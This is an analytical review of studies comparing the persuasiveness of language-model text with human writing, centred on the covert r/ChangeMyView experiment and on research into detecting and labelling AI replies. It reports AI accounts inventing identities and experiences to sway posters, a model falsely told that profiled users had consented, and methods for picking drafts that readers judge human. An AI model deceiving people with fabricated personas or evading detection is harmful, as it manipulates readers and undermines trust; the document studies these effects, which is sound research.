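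The left-leaning half is therefore the fairer test, and there GPT-4 was about as persuasive as professionals writing for their own side, which is still impressive for a model from 2023. But each position had only three consultant messages, so one weak message could noticeably lower the average. The researchers add that consultants normally work in teams over weeks and seldom write texts of eight to twelve sentences.

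A language model can write for any side on request, which may itself be an advantage. A campaign that wants to argue both sides of a dispute, as some influence operations do, would otherwise need writers who believe each side or can pretend convincingly.

The experiment also had GPT-4 write to some groups as a partisan Democrat or Republican, without naming the party. Matching this persona to the reader's party gave no reliable advantage over GPT-4 writing without a persona, whether the message argued for a claim (1.2 points better) or against it (1.3 points worse). Readers identified the intended party only 46 per cent of the time, so GPT-4 may have portrayed the personas poorly.

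Hackenburg and colleagues found exceptions when they compared a persona from the reader's own party with one from the other party. The matching persona did 4.3 points better when arguing that elections are rigged and 3.7 points better against vaccine mandates. Real operations can also use open party labels, which the researchers forbade because earlier work had found them persuasive.

### LLM replies against comments that earned a delta

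None of the policy messages replied to anything a reader had written. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) came closer by having models reply to posts from r/ChangeMyView. The researchers gave each model the post and told it that it had one chance to change the author's view. The human baseline was about as strong as a forum can supply, because it used comments that had earned a delta, which users award to comments that change their view. The posts date from before 2016, so no language model could have written the human comments.

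Crowdworkers then read 100 posts, each with one delta-winning comment and one GPT-3.5 reply, and picked the reply they thought more likely to change the poster's mind. Three people judged each pair, and the majority chose GPT-3.5 in 83 of the 100. The judges agreed fairly closely, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The human comments had already persuaded the posters they addressed, but the posters never saw GPT-3.5's replies, so this result doesn't show that GPT-3.5 was more persuasive than the best Reddit comments. As Dönmez and Falenska acknowledge, the crowdworkers were guessing what would persuade a stranger. Either GPT-3.5's replies would have persuaded posters even more effectively than comments known to have worked, or onlookers are poor judges of what persuades a poster.

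Me-too agreement probably explains part of the crowdworkers' preference for the LLM replies. Most crowdworkers agreed with 92 of the 100 LLM replies but only 66 of the human comments. In 42 cases they agreed with only one of the two texts, and in 37 of these they found that text more persuasive. Knowledge seems to have mattered less to the crowdworkers than to real posters. According to software that labels a text's social intent, delta-winning comments across the full set of posts had 84 per cent higher odds of conveying knowledge than other comments, while the models' replies had 47 per cent lower odds than the delta winners. The models nearly always expressed trust in the poster, often with the phrase that gave the paper its title. For the crowdworkers' 100 posts, the researchers made sure that half of GPT-3.5's replies conveyed both knowledge and trust and half conveyed trust without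 knowledge. The crowdworkers preferred GPT-3.5 about as often in either case.

The human comments may also have seemed less persuasive because they were shown alone. A delta often comes after several replies back and forth, and the researchers counted all the winner's earlier comments in that conversation as view-changing. A crowdworker might have seen an opening remark whose persuasiveness depended on later comments.

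The 83 per cent figure could still be relevant to how replies affect bystanders. The crowdworkers were bystanders themselves, and a reply that bystanders find sensible and agreeable might change their minds even if it doesn't change the poster's. To test this, the researchers would have had to ask the crowdworkers for their own stance before and after reading.

### Averaging the comparisons

Hölbling and colleagues combined twelve comparisons with 17,422 participants to reach their average of 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.05 to 0.09, which on the congestion-charge scale is from 1.2 points in people's favour to 2.3 points in the models' favour. A typical message in the experiments by Bai and colleagues moved readers by two to four points, so the interval includes differences large enough to matter to a campaign.

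An earlier version of the analysis, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, included eight studies and found an average difference of 0.01. Huang and Wang, in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and also found AI and people equally persuasive overall, though their studies extend to virtual assistants and robot journalists. The average is fairly stable, but the individual results vary. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76 per cent of the variation among their twelve results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance.

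Hölbling and colleagues looked for the source of those differences in the model, the subject and whether people read one message or had a conversation. None of the three explained much alone, but together they appeared to explain 82 per cent of the differences. Relative to people, the models did better in conversations than in single messages, and less well on politics than on health. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because each of the seven studies has a combination of model family, subject and format that no other study shares. The analysis fits six numbers to those seven combinations, so it would fit well almost whatever the truth was. It also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are more persuasive than GPT-4, other things being equal, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues themselves warn of overfitting.

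The search for the pooled studies ended in May 2025, before the consultants' experiment appeared in its journal, and the newest model included is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which several generations have since replaced. Five of the twelve results come from conversations and none from replies in a thread. For the vaccine messages, the analysis used readers' ratings of effectiveness, although Karinshak and colleagues had also measured attitudes. Because the pool combines such different settings and measures, its average of zero is a poor predictor of the effect in any particular use.

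How a study measures success seems to matter at least as much as any factor the analysis tested. When readers choose between two texts, they pick the model's 62 per cent of the time against fact-checkers, 76 per cent against Twitter users and 83 per cent against delta winners. But models do about as well as laypeople, and as consultants who believe what they are writing, when researchers measure support for a policy. The main exception is the attitudes of unvaccinated people in the CDC comparison, where the researchers had selected GPT-3's best messages.

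A message can win most side-by-side comparisons without changing more minds than its rival, because a comparison records which text readers think is better but not by how much. If every reader finds one message slightly clearer and chooses it, it wins 100 per cent of the comparisons, even if both messages shift support by three points. Seeing the texts side by side also draws attention to small differences in polish that someone who read only one would not notice.

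### From a survey page to a thread

Making participants look at the messages probably favors the models. In the first two policy experiments, the LLM messages averaged 237 words and the laypeople's 200, and participants had to look at them. People reading online comments can stop after the first line. Suppose an LLM reply shifts readers who finish it by four points, a person's shorter reply shifts them by three, and neither affects anyone else. If 20 in 100 people finish the LLM reply and 30 in 100 finish the person's, the person's reply has the larger average effect, 0.9 points compared with 0.8.

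An operator can ask a model for 40 words instead of 200. GPT-3's vaccine messages averaged 49 words and did better than the CDC's longer posts. But readers of the policy messages credited the model-written ones with facts and logical reasoning, and a two-sentence reply has less room for either.

The models might have been at a disadvantage because they had no post to answer. Bai and colleagues gave GPT-3 a policy and a word count, so it had to guess readers' objections, whereas a reply can address an objection somebody has just typed. People can do this too, and it is unclear who gains more from it. Posters have also committed themselves in public, while survey participants recorded their views privately on a slider and lost nothing by moving it back.

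The result probably depends most on which people the model is compared with. Guntuku, who studies vaccine chatbots, argues in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* that researchers should compare AI tools with "realistic alternatives". For a campaign with a budget, the alternative might be a consultant. Under an ordinary post, it is whatever other users would have written, which is often an insult or nothing. The laypeople in the policy experiments were writing for a prize, which makes them far better than the average commenter, so a model that only equals them could still be more persuasive than most people in a real thread.

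## The covert experiment on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView

The covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView ran from November 2024 to March 2025. It became known as the University of Zurich experiment because a researcher there had planned it and submitted it to the university's ethics committee. The university says the lead researcher left in September 2024, before starting the study, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

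The researchers never published a full paper. Their results come from an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, which they wrote while the experiment was still running, so its figures are interim.

### How the accounts worked

r/ChangeMyView has almost four million users. Its rules require any comment that answers a post directly, known as a root-level comment, to challenge or question at least one part of the poster's view. Comments further down the thread may agree with the poster or argue with somebody else, and either kind can earn a delta. This rule makes root-level comments a better human baseline than the comments under a typical Facebook post, most of which give no reasons, although a one-line question also satisfies it. The moderators also ban bots and undisclosed AI text.

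As an example of how the forum works, the abstract describes a poster who wanted higher pay for teachers of subjects that schools struggle to staff. One commenter answered that unequal pay would make colleagues resentful and push pupils towards whatever the market valued. That commenter received a delta for raising factors the poster had ignored, and so did someone who argued for paying all teachers more. Neither delta necessarily meant that the poster had given up the original view.

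The accounts did not answer every post. A language model with web search first rejected any post that required knowledge of events after December 2023, because at least one of the models that wrote the replies had no later training data. Software then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, keeping the mix of topics and reading difficulty similar across them:

- In the generic condition, the model saw only the post's title and text.
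- In the personalised condition, it also saw the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had earned deltas.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the replies in the generic and personalised conditions. In all three conditions, the system produced 16 candidate replies to each post, and a language model compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content. An account then posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes, typically about 15.

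The experiment therefore tested replies that a model ranked best out of 16 drafts, while most people on Reddit presumably post the first thing they write. The selection is realistic, since a propagandist could run the same tournament very cheaply. But no condition used an unranked draft, so it is unclear how much the ranking helped.

### About 70 deltas

The accounts replied to 1,061 posts. The researchers excluded posts that had since been deleted and calculated persuasion rates from the remaining 478.

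| | Persuasive rate | 95% confidence interval | Approximate deltas | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.25 | 29 | 99th | 98th |
| Generic | 0.17 | 0.12 to 0.23 | 27 | 98th | 96th |
| Community-aligned | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 14 | 88th | 75th |
| Human root-level comments | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.03 | | | |

The abstract does not give the size of each group, so the delta counts were calculated by assuming three roughly equal groups of about 159 posts each. The widths of the intervals fit that assumption. The accounts earned about 70 deltas from 478 posts in total, a rate of 14.6 per cent. The human rate before rounding was 2.7 per cent, so LLM replies earned deltas about 5.4 times as often.

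Seventy is a small number, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Even for the community-aligned replies, which did worst of the model-written ones, the interval is entirely above the one for human replies.

The sample is too small to show whether personalising the replies made them more persuasive. The personalised replies led the generic ones by 1.2 percentage points, with an interval of roughly −7 to 10 points, so personalising could have made replies much more persuasive, made no difference or made them somewhat less persuasive. Experiments with chatbots have tested personalisation on far larger samples.

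The community-aligned replies trailed the generic ones by about eight points, with an interval (roughly 0.5 to 15) that barely excludes zero. Training a model to write like successful Redditors may have made it less persuasive, but the two conditions also used different models. Claude and Llama helped write the generic replies, while every community-aligned reply came from GPT-4o. The CMV Mod Team (2025) complained in *META*, its announcement of the experiment, that using several models made the findings hard to interpret. This is a fair objection to comparing these two conditions, but a much weaker objection to the overall gap between models and people.

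The percentiles compare the accounts with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The experts among them had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. Only about one expert in 50 had a higher rate than the personalised replies. This ranking is more impressive because some people with only 30 comments will have a high rate by chance, which makes the top percentiles harder for the accounts' average to reach.

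The way the researchers counted comments may be a problem, however. A person who wins a delta after four comments in one thread has a rate of 25 per cent if every comment counts, and 100 per cent if only the first one does. For the overall human baseline, the researchers counted only root-level comments and credited them with any delta awarded in the discussion underneath, which raises the human rate. The abstract doesn't specify whether they did the same for individual users. If they did not, the percentiles overstate the accounts' performance, because the accounts rarely commented twice in the same thread.

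### Comparing the replies with human comments

The researchers randomised which kind of LLM reply a post received, but not whether it received an LLM reply or a human one. The comparison between models and people is therefore observational, even though it took place inside a field experiment.

The two groups of comments may differ partly because of the topic filter, which removed posts about recent events. Those months included a US presidential election and a change of government, and people may be especially reluctant to change their minds about such subjects. If the human baseline includes comments on those posts, it could be lower for that reason alone.

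The abstract doesn't specify which posts the human comments answered, but the researchers may have used only comments on posts that their own accounts had answered. An interval that rounds to 0.02 to 0.03 implies a sample of at most about 45,000 comments. The forum receives about 7,000 comments a day, according to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, which amounts to more than 800,000 in four months. Even if only a tenth of those were root-level, there would be about twice as many as the interval allows. If the researchers did restrict the sample in this way, the filter affected both sides equally. It would still affect the percentiles, which come from users' records over the previous year on posts of every kind.

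The accounts also replied quickly, and Tan and colleagues found that early challengers on this forum had a threefold advantage. Posts in the older collection that Dönmez and Falenska used average 59 comments each. If 20 of those reply directly to the post, then at a rate of 2.7 per cent they would earn about half a delta in total, mostly for whoever arrived early. The low rate per comment partly reflects this competition for the poster's attention, so it doesn't show that people are very bad at persuasion.

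The researchers report that their results held when they controlled for the time between a post and each comment, and were consistent across topics and reading levels. The abstract gives no figures for these checks, but a rough calculation supports them on timing. Suppose every LLM reply had the full threefold advantage of an early comment, and every human comment in the baseline was late. Early human comments would then earn deltas about 8.1 per cent of the time, and the LLM replies' rate of 14.6 per cent would still be 1.8 times as high.

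People also choose which posts to answer, presumably preferring subjects they know something about, while the accounts answered whatever passed the filter. This probably favours the human commenters, so the models' advantage on a random post might be larger than in this comparison.

### The discarded posts

The researchers discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts (55 per cent) because they had been deleted. A poster who awards a delta has usually stayed to read the comments, while someone who regrets posting may delete the thread within an hour. The remaining posts therefore probably came from more engaged posters, who award more deltas to all commenters.

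In the worst case for the models, none of the discarded posts produced a delta. The accounts would then have earned about 70 deltas from 1,061 posts, or 6.6 per cent, still 2.4 times the human rate.

That comparison is fair only if the human rate already includes comments on deleted posts. If the researchers left those out, as they did for the models, the human rate needs the same adjustment. If human comments were spread evenly across surviving and deleted posts, and all those on deleted posts are counted as failures, the human rate would fall from 2.7 to about 1.2 per cent and the models' advantage would again be 5.4 to one.

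Deletion could still bias the comparison if the LLM replies influenced which posts disappeared. A poster annoyed by a confident reply might delete the thread, removing that failure from the results. But the models' advantage disappears only under two harsh assumptions combined: that the accounts got the full benefit of posting early, and that every discarded post counts against the models and none against people. The rates are then 6.6 per cent for the models and 8.1 per cent for people.

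Totals for the whole experiment suggest that the worst case is too pessimistic. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or 7.7 per cent, apparently without excluding deleted posts. That is 67 more deltas than the abstract's rates imply. Some probably came from posts the accounts answered after the researchers wrote the abstract, and others may have come from posts the researchers discarded.

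### What a delta leaves out

Posters on r/ChangeMyView are open to persuasion and can award deltas for partial changes of view. This applies equally to human and LLM comments, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, but it limits how far the gap generalizes to political replies elsewhere. Someone who posts an angry message about immigration on X hasn't asked for counterarguments, and X has no custom of rewarding them.

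Many of the posts weren't political, either. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) lists diversity programmes and the housing crisis among the subjects, but also pit bulls and whether browsing Reddit is a waste of time. The researchers reported consistent results across topics, which is somewhat reassuring, but with about 70 deltas in total, each topic can have received only a handful.

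LLM replies can earn five times as many deltas as human comments without moving posters five times as far. Suppose posters award a delta whenever a comment shifts their view by at least ten points out of 100, and human comments shift it by five points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6. About 3 per cent of human comments would then earn a delta. If LLM replies had the same spread but an average of 7.3 points, about 15 per cent would earn one. The rate of deltas would be five times as high, though the average shift would be less than one and a half times as large. These numbers are invented, and others would give a different ratio, but the same effect could explain why the experiment found a wide gap in deltas while survey experiments find small gaps in attitudes.

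The experiment did not measure bystanders' views. The accounts collected more than 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's score for votes received, so other readers evidently liked many of the replies, but those readers may already have agreed with what the replies said.

Some of the commenters and posters may have been bots or used AI. The Atlantic points out that using other commenters as the human baseline means assuming none of them used AI to sharpen their arguments. If some did, and it helped them, the true gap between models and unaided people is larger than the measured one. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, suggest that the researchers' models may have been persuading other models. That could inflate the result only if automated posters were common and gave deltas more readily to LLM text than to human text. They give no evidence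 of either, but they reasonably object that the researchers didn't control for bots and trolls.

Altogether, this is fairly good evidence that the accounts earned deltas more often than the average commenter, but much weaker evidence that they would outperform a capable person who replied within 15 minutes, wrote 16 drafts and was willing to lie about their life.

### Invented lives and borrowed authority

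The accounts often lied in their comments. After the moderators released an archive of these comments, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of them, from 33 accounts, in *How Far Did They Go?*. The median comment was 226 words long, closer to the length of the essays in survey experiments than to that of a typical reply on X.

In 43 per cent of the comments, the account claimed an identity or experience, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a history of trauma. The Decoder describes one account that argued against a ban on paid surrogacy while claiming to have been a surrogate mother. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes another that said it worked at a domestic violence shelter and had seen the harm done by setting men against women.

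The Decoder suggests that these identities were part of the personalised condition. They probably appeared in other conditions too, because if the three conditions were about the same size, personalised replies made up only a third of the total. The personalised condition also supplied facts about the poster rather than a character for the account.

Jaidka and Ahmed also counted appeals to authority and signs of agreement or disagreement.

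| What the comment contained | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreement, correction or a challenge to a premise | 93% |
| Some agreement or concession | 73% |
| Appeal to an outside source such as a law or a study | 75% |
| Appeal to personal experience | 65% |
| Appeal to formal credentials | 4% |

Most comments must have combined a concession with a disagreement, since the two shares add up to far more than 100 per cent. Conceding a point first is common advice for persuading people. The reliance on personal experience is more troubling, because the experience was invented. A program can make up a relevant job or illness for every post it answers, while an honest human commenter is limited to what they have experienced.

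Jaidka and Ahmed argue that the accounts wrote very differently from people. In earlier studies of human arguments on the forum, most comments made no appeal to authority, and agreement and disagreement were about equally common. But those comments came from other threads, and Jaidka and Ahmed say that comparing the accounts with people in the same threads is a priority for future work. Length could also explain part of the difference, since a 226-word comment has more room for a citation and an anecdote than a two-line one.

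A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, did all the labelling. It belongs to the same family as one of the models that wrote the comments. The researchers checked its identity labels on 100 comments and found no systematic errors. For the labels in the table above, they relied on an earlier study's validation of the same scheme.

Some of the identity labels look too broad. Jaidka and Ahmed define "identity targeting" as a reference to the characteristics of the person being answered, and they report it in 46 per cent of comments. But their examples include one where the model marked "Teenagers" in a comment about whether teenagers seek out diagnoses to be fashionable, and another where it marked "American tourists". These are groups under discussion, and nothing suggests that the poster belonged to them. The 46 per cent figure therefore probably overstates how often the accounts used a poster's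 own identity. The figure for invented identities is less affected because it depends on first-person claims.

The team more thoroughly tested the labels for eight mental shortcuts, such as treating a vivid case as proof that something is common, which the model found in 44 per cent of comments. Two people reviewed 400 of these labels and agreed with the model about 95 per cent of the time. But the researchers had already used those 400 cases to improve the model's instructions, so they describe that accuracy as an upper bound. They also call confirmation bias (here, dismissing evidence against one's own view) especially prevalent, though by their count it appeared in 24 per cent of comments and was only the fifth most common of the eight.

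None of this shows which tactics worked. The archive doesn't identify the condition behind each comment, and Jaidka and Ahmed studied only the text, without comparing comments that earned deltas with those that didn't. Invented experience may explain much of the accounts' success, or posters may have cared mainly about the arguments. The answer matters for honestly labeled LLM replies because they couldn't use invented experience.

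Jaidka and Ahmed count 1,515 threads in the archive, 454 more than the 1,061 posts reported in the abstract. The abstract's early date probably explains some of the gap, and a few of the threads may come from outside r/ChangeMyView, since the archive covers five Reddit forums. The archive may also include comments that hardly anyone saw. Ho reports that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of the researchers' first 34 accounts within two weeks, hiding their comments from other users. The archive's 33 accounts must include most of those 21. Without the researchers' own data, nobody outside the team can tell which comments went into the published rates.

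### The backlash and the chance of a repeat

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The CMV Mod Team said it would have refused permission. It also said the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" the ethics committee had reviewed to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* printed the instructions for profiling users, in which the researchers falsely told the model that those users had given informed consent.

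The researchers argued that people behave differently when they know somebody may be trying to persuade them, so only an unaware audience could show what a real propagandist might achieve. This is a serious scientific argument, but the researchers could have told the moderators and still kept posters unaware. Before the study, the ethics committee had called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules, though its advice wasn't binding. The university later formally warned the lead researcher but maintained that the risks were minimal and the findings were important enough to publish.

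Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers apologised, decided not to publish and took the draft offline. Retraction Watch kept a copy with its article *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), so the figures are still available. But the team remains anonymous. Without a final paper, readers can't check how the results changed after the abstract or how closely the analysis followed the registered plan. The Atlantic concludes that the accuracy of the main finding will probably never be fully assessed.

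An exact repeat is unlikely, partly because an ethics committee would probably reject it. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* says that Reddit has since refined its automated detection, so more accounts might be removed before anyone read their comments. Posters who know about the experiment may also be slower to trust a stranger whose life story fits the topic perfectly. A new study would presumably use newer models than those of 2024, so a different result could have several causes.

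The moderators prefer OpenAI's approach, which used archived threads from the forum. According to Alpert and Adams, OpenAI recruited testers to evaluate the arguments. That avoids deceiving anyone, but it measures how persuasive the testers find an argument, so it can't replace a test of whether posters change their own minds.

Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, condemn the Zurich experiment but defend live experiments whose researchers are open about what they do. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. Researchers can also study covert persuasion with recruited participants. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, did this with a chatbot that quietly argued against its users' views.

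Researchers could repeat the experiment openly by recruiting r/ChangeMyView posters who agree that some replies may come from a model, without telling them which. They would randomly assign each post an LLM reply or one from a motivated person, posted after the same delay, and would keep deleted posts in the count. The study wouldn't have to be large. If human replies truly earned deltas 2.7 per cent of the time and LLM replies 14.6 per cent, about 85 posts in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the rate for quick human replies is actually 8.1 per cent, each group would need about 370.

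## Whether readers recognise LLM replies, and whether it matters

For four months, language models secretly wrote some of the replies that users of r/ChangeMyView received, and the users apparently never noticed. Most experiments suggest that readers usually don't. Noticing might not have changed much, because a reader who learns that a model wrote an argument can still find it convincing.

### Misleading cues

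Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, studied why people are so bad at recognising text written by language models. In six experiments, 4,600 people read profile texts of the kind found on job, dating and holiday-rental sites, some written by real users and some by language models. In the three main experiments, they identified the source 50 to 52 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. Paying people for correct answers didn't help (51.6 per cent), and neither did telling them after each answer whether they were right (51.2 per cent).

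Participants did, however, agree with one another slightly more often than expected by chance, which suggests that they relied on the same cues. Most of those cues either didn't help them recognise LLM replies or misled them.

| Feature of the text | Who readers thought wrote it | Who was more likely to have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical passages | A machine | A machine |
| Repetition | A machine | A machine |
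| Grammatical mistakes | A machine | A person |
| Long words or unusual word pairs | A machine | A person |
| "I", or mentions of family | A person | No clear difference |

A separate group of readers marked profiles that seemed nonsensical or repetitive, without having to guess who wrote them. A rule based only on those marks identified the source correctly 58.8 per cent of the time. The machine text therefore had visible flaws, but participants also relied on misleading cues, which cancelled most of the benefit of spotting those flaws.

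An operator can exploit those cues. Jakesch and colleagues trained software to predict which profiles readers would think a person had written, then used it to select machine-written ones. Readers judged 65.7 per cent of the selected profiles to be human-written, compared with 51.7 per cent of the profiles people had written. Anyone posting replies could select drafts in the same way, and the method would probably favour drafts such as a first-person story about a sick parent.

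Something similar may happen with political speech. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues had a cross-section of the British public judge answers to questions from the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. People found a model's imitations of the panellists more authentic and relevant than the panellists' real answers. But the panellists were speaking live, so the model's tidy written answers had an obvious advantage over their transcripts.

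### Bots and people in the same thread

Unlike profiles and debate answers, replies are part of a conversation, which might give a bot away. Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024), in *LLMs Among Us*, tested this on a private server running Mastodon, a social network similar to X. Thirty-six people discussed world politics with 30 bots in three rounds of four days each. The bots used ten personas, each run on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The participants knew that some accounts were bots but not how many. When asked which accounts were bots, they were right 42 per cent of the time.

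A score of 42 per cent is worse than tossing a coin. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024), Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues report a follow-up experiment that helps to explain why. They showed 1,095 new readers the first five responses in each of two threads from the server and asked them to mark the bots. These readers also scored 42 per cent. In every 100 judgements, they seem to have mistaken a bot for a person 49 times, which leaves about nine times when they mistook a person for a bot. Anyone who had marked every response as a bot would therefore have scored at least 49 per cent.

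Only 54 of the 1,095 readers classified all five responses in a thread correctly, and two did so for both threads. If everyone had guessed at random, about 67 would have got one thread entirely right and one person would have got both right.

Assuming that an account is human is sensible where bots are rare. Bots wrote 85 per cent of the responses on this server, so that assumption misled readers far more often than it would in most real threads. The human participants were also hard to recognise, because the researchers had given each of them a persona to play, written in the same style as the bots' instructions. The 42 per cent figure is therefore decent evidence that bots can pass as human in a thread, but it probably exaggerates how badly readers would do elsewhere.

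A bot's persona affected detection much more than its underlying model did. In the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*, two of the bots that people detected least often had the personas of organised, strategic women who shared political opinions.

*The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) ran a fairer test, showing 203 people a real Reddit thread beside one that a model had written under the same post, with the same length and structure. Participants picked the real thread 66 per cent of the time when GPT-4o had written the other, and 56 per cent when Llama 3 70B had. The best participants mostly mentioned tone and formality, and some found the fake users too polite or too ready to agree. Readers would probably score even lower in a feed, where nobody tells them that one of two threads is fake.

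Newer models haven't made LLM text easier to recognise. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small open model Gemma 3 rewrite real LinkedIn posts. The 214 participants judged authorship correctly 49 per cent of the time. They recognised 67.3 per cent of the untouched posts and 43.0 per cent of the rewritten ones, which made up three quarters of the total. With an even mix, they would have scored about 55 per cent, slightly better than guessing. These results apply best to LLM-assisted replies, since a person wrote every first draft.

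Some much larger studies provide weaker evidence than their size suggests. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news fragments from 1,054 people and concluded that readers can't tell machine-written text from human text. But about 98 per cent of the fragments were machine-written, so perhaps 50 of the judgements concerned human text, which is too few to establish much.

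Practice seems to help people recognise LLM writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked five people who often write with language models to label 300 articles as human-written or AI-generated. Their majority vote was wrong about only one article. The articles were full-length, so it is unclear how well these readers would do with a two-sentence reply. A busy thread may still contain a few such readers, and one of them could warn the others.

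### What software can detect

Text that looks human to readers can still differ measurably from human text. In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025) took 2016 threads from two Reddit forums, one for supporters of Donald Trump and one for supporters of Hillary Clinton. They removed the last comment from a thread, showed GPT-4 earlier comments by the user who had posted it, and had GPT-4 write a replacement in that user's style. In other versions, they gave GPT-4 an invented history of supporting or opposing the forum's candidate.

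Cirulli and colleagues report that their generated comments are hard or impossible to tell from real ones by eye. They based this on looking at random samples themselves and didn't test it on readers.

They then converted every comment into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that act as coordinates for the text. Comments with similar content have nearby coordinates, so two complaints about taxes are closer together than a complaint about taxes and a joke about football. The real comments and GPT-4's comments clustered in different regions.

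A simple classifier learned to pick out real users. On users it hadn't seen before, it scored about 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed users and false matches. Its task was easier than a reader's because it used the average position of all of a user's comments (about 14 per user in the Trump forum and 52 in the Clinton forum) and had trained on text from the same model and prompts. A platform can also see an account's whole history, but it won't usually know which model or prompt an operator is using.

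Single replies are harder to recognise. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, had nine open models write one-sentence replies to posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit's r/politics. A trained classifier told these from human replies with at least 85 per cent accuracy. After the researchers improved the prompts and selected the best of 20 drafts, accuracy fell to between 70 and 80 per cent. Toxicity and emotional tone were among the most reliable differences, which fits what the best readers of the Reddit threads had noticed.

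A classifier that is 75 per cent accurate isn't accurate enough to justify removing the replies it flags. Suppose a model wrote 50 of every 1,000 replies, and the classifier correctly labels three-quarters of the LLM replies and three-quarters of the human ones. It would flag about 38 LLM replies and about 238 human ones, so 86 per cent of the flagged replies would be from people.

Current models do far better on longer texts. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97 per cent of fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. Those documents averaged 751 words and included essays, news and fiction. When a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or polished the prose, even Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on a smaller sample, missed about one in five.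 The covert comments on r/ChangeMyView, with a median of 226 words, might be long enough for such a detector, but a 20-word reply on X contains much less evidence.

Detection is improving quickly, however. On the same smaller sample, GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly identified who wrote the prose only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for Fable 5.2. Pagan and colleagues used an older kind of classifier, so today's best models might also do better on short replies.

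### What a label does to persuasion

Detecting LLM replies would reduce their influence if platforms then removed them, but if platforms only labelled them, the benefit would depend on how readers respond to the label. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested the effect of such labels in 2024 with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers randomly labelled the message as written by an expert AI model, labelled it as written by a human policy expert, or named no author.

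The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6 per cent believed it, so disbelief can't explain the results.

| Comparison | Difference in attitude change, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |
| AI label against no label | 0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |
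| AI label against human label, excluding people who disbelieved their label | −1.82 | −3.74 to 0.10 |

At the usual level of confidence, the first interval rules out that thinking an AI rather than a person wrote the message reduced readers' average shift by more than 2.89 points, or about 30 per cent. An AI label therefore didn't cancel or even halve the messages' effect. But the interval is compatible with a loss of one or two points, which could matter in a close vote, and with a gain of up to 0.8. Gallegos and colleagues designed the experiment to detect a three-point gap, which took about 500 people per label. Detecting a one-point gap would take nine times as many.

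The second comparison is more relevant to a law that requires AI labels, because human-written text would usually carry no label. In that comparison, the largest plausible loss is 1.73 points, or 18 per cent of the average shift. But only 39 per cent of readers who saw no label thought a person had written the message, while 31 per cent thought an AI had and the rest were unsure.

These percentages may be too low, because the experiment had no control group and some of the 9.74 points may not be persuasion. The lack of a control group shouldn't bias the comparisons between labels, but if the messages' true effect was only five points, a loss of 2.89 points would be more than half of it.

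The third comparison suggests that the AI label may make a reply less persuasive, but it is less trustworthy than the first. It excludes 57 people who doubted the human label and only 29 who doubted the AI label, so the groups are no longer strictly random. People who suspect that a machine wrote a supposedly human text may also be harder to persuade, in which case leaving them out would make the human label seem more persuasive.

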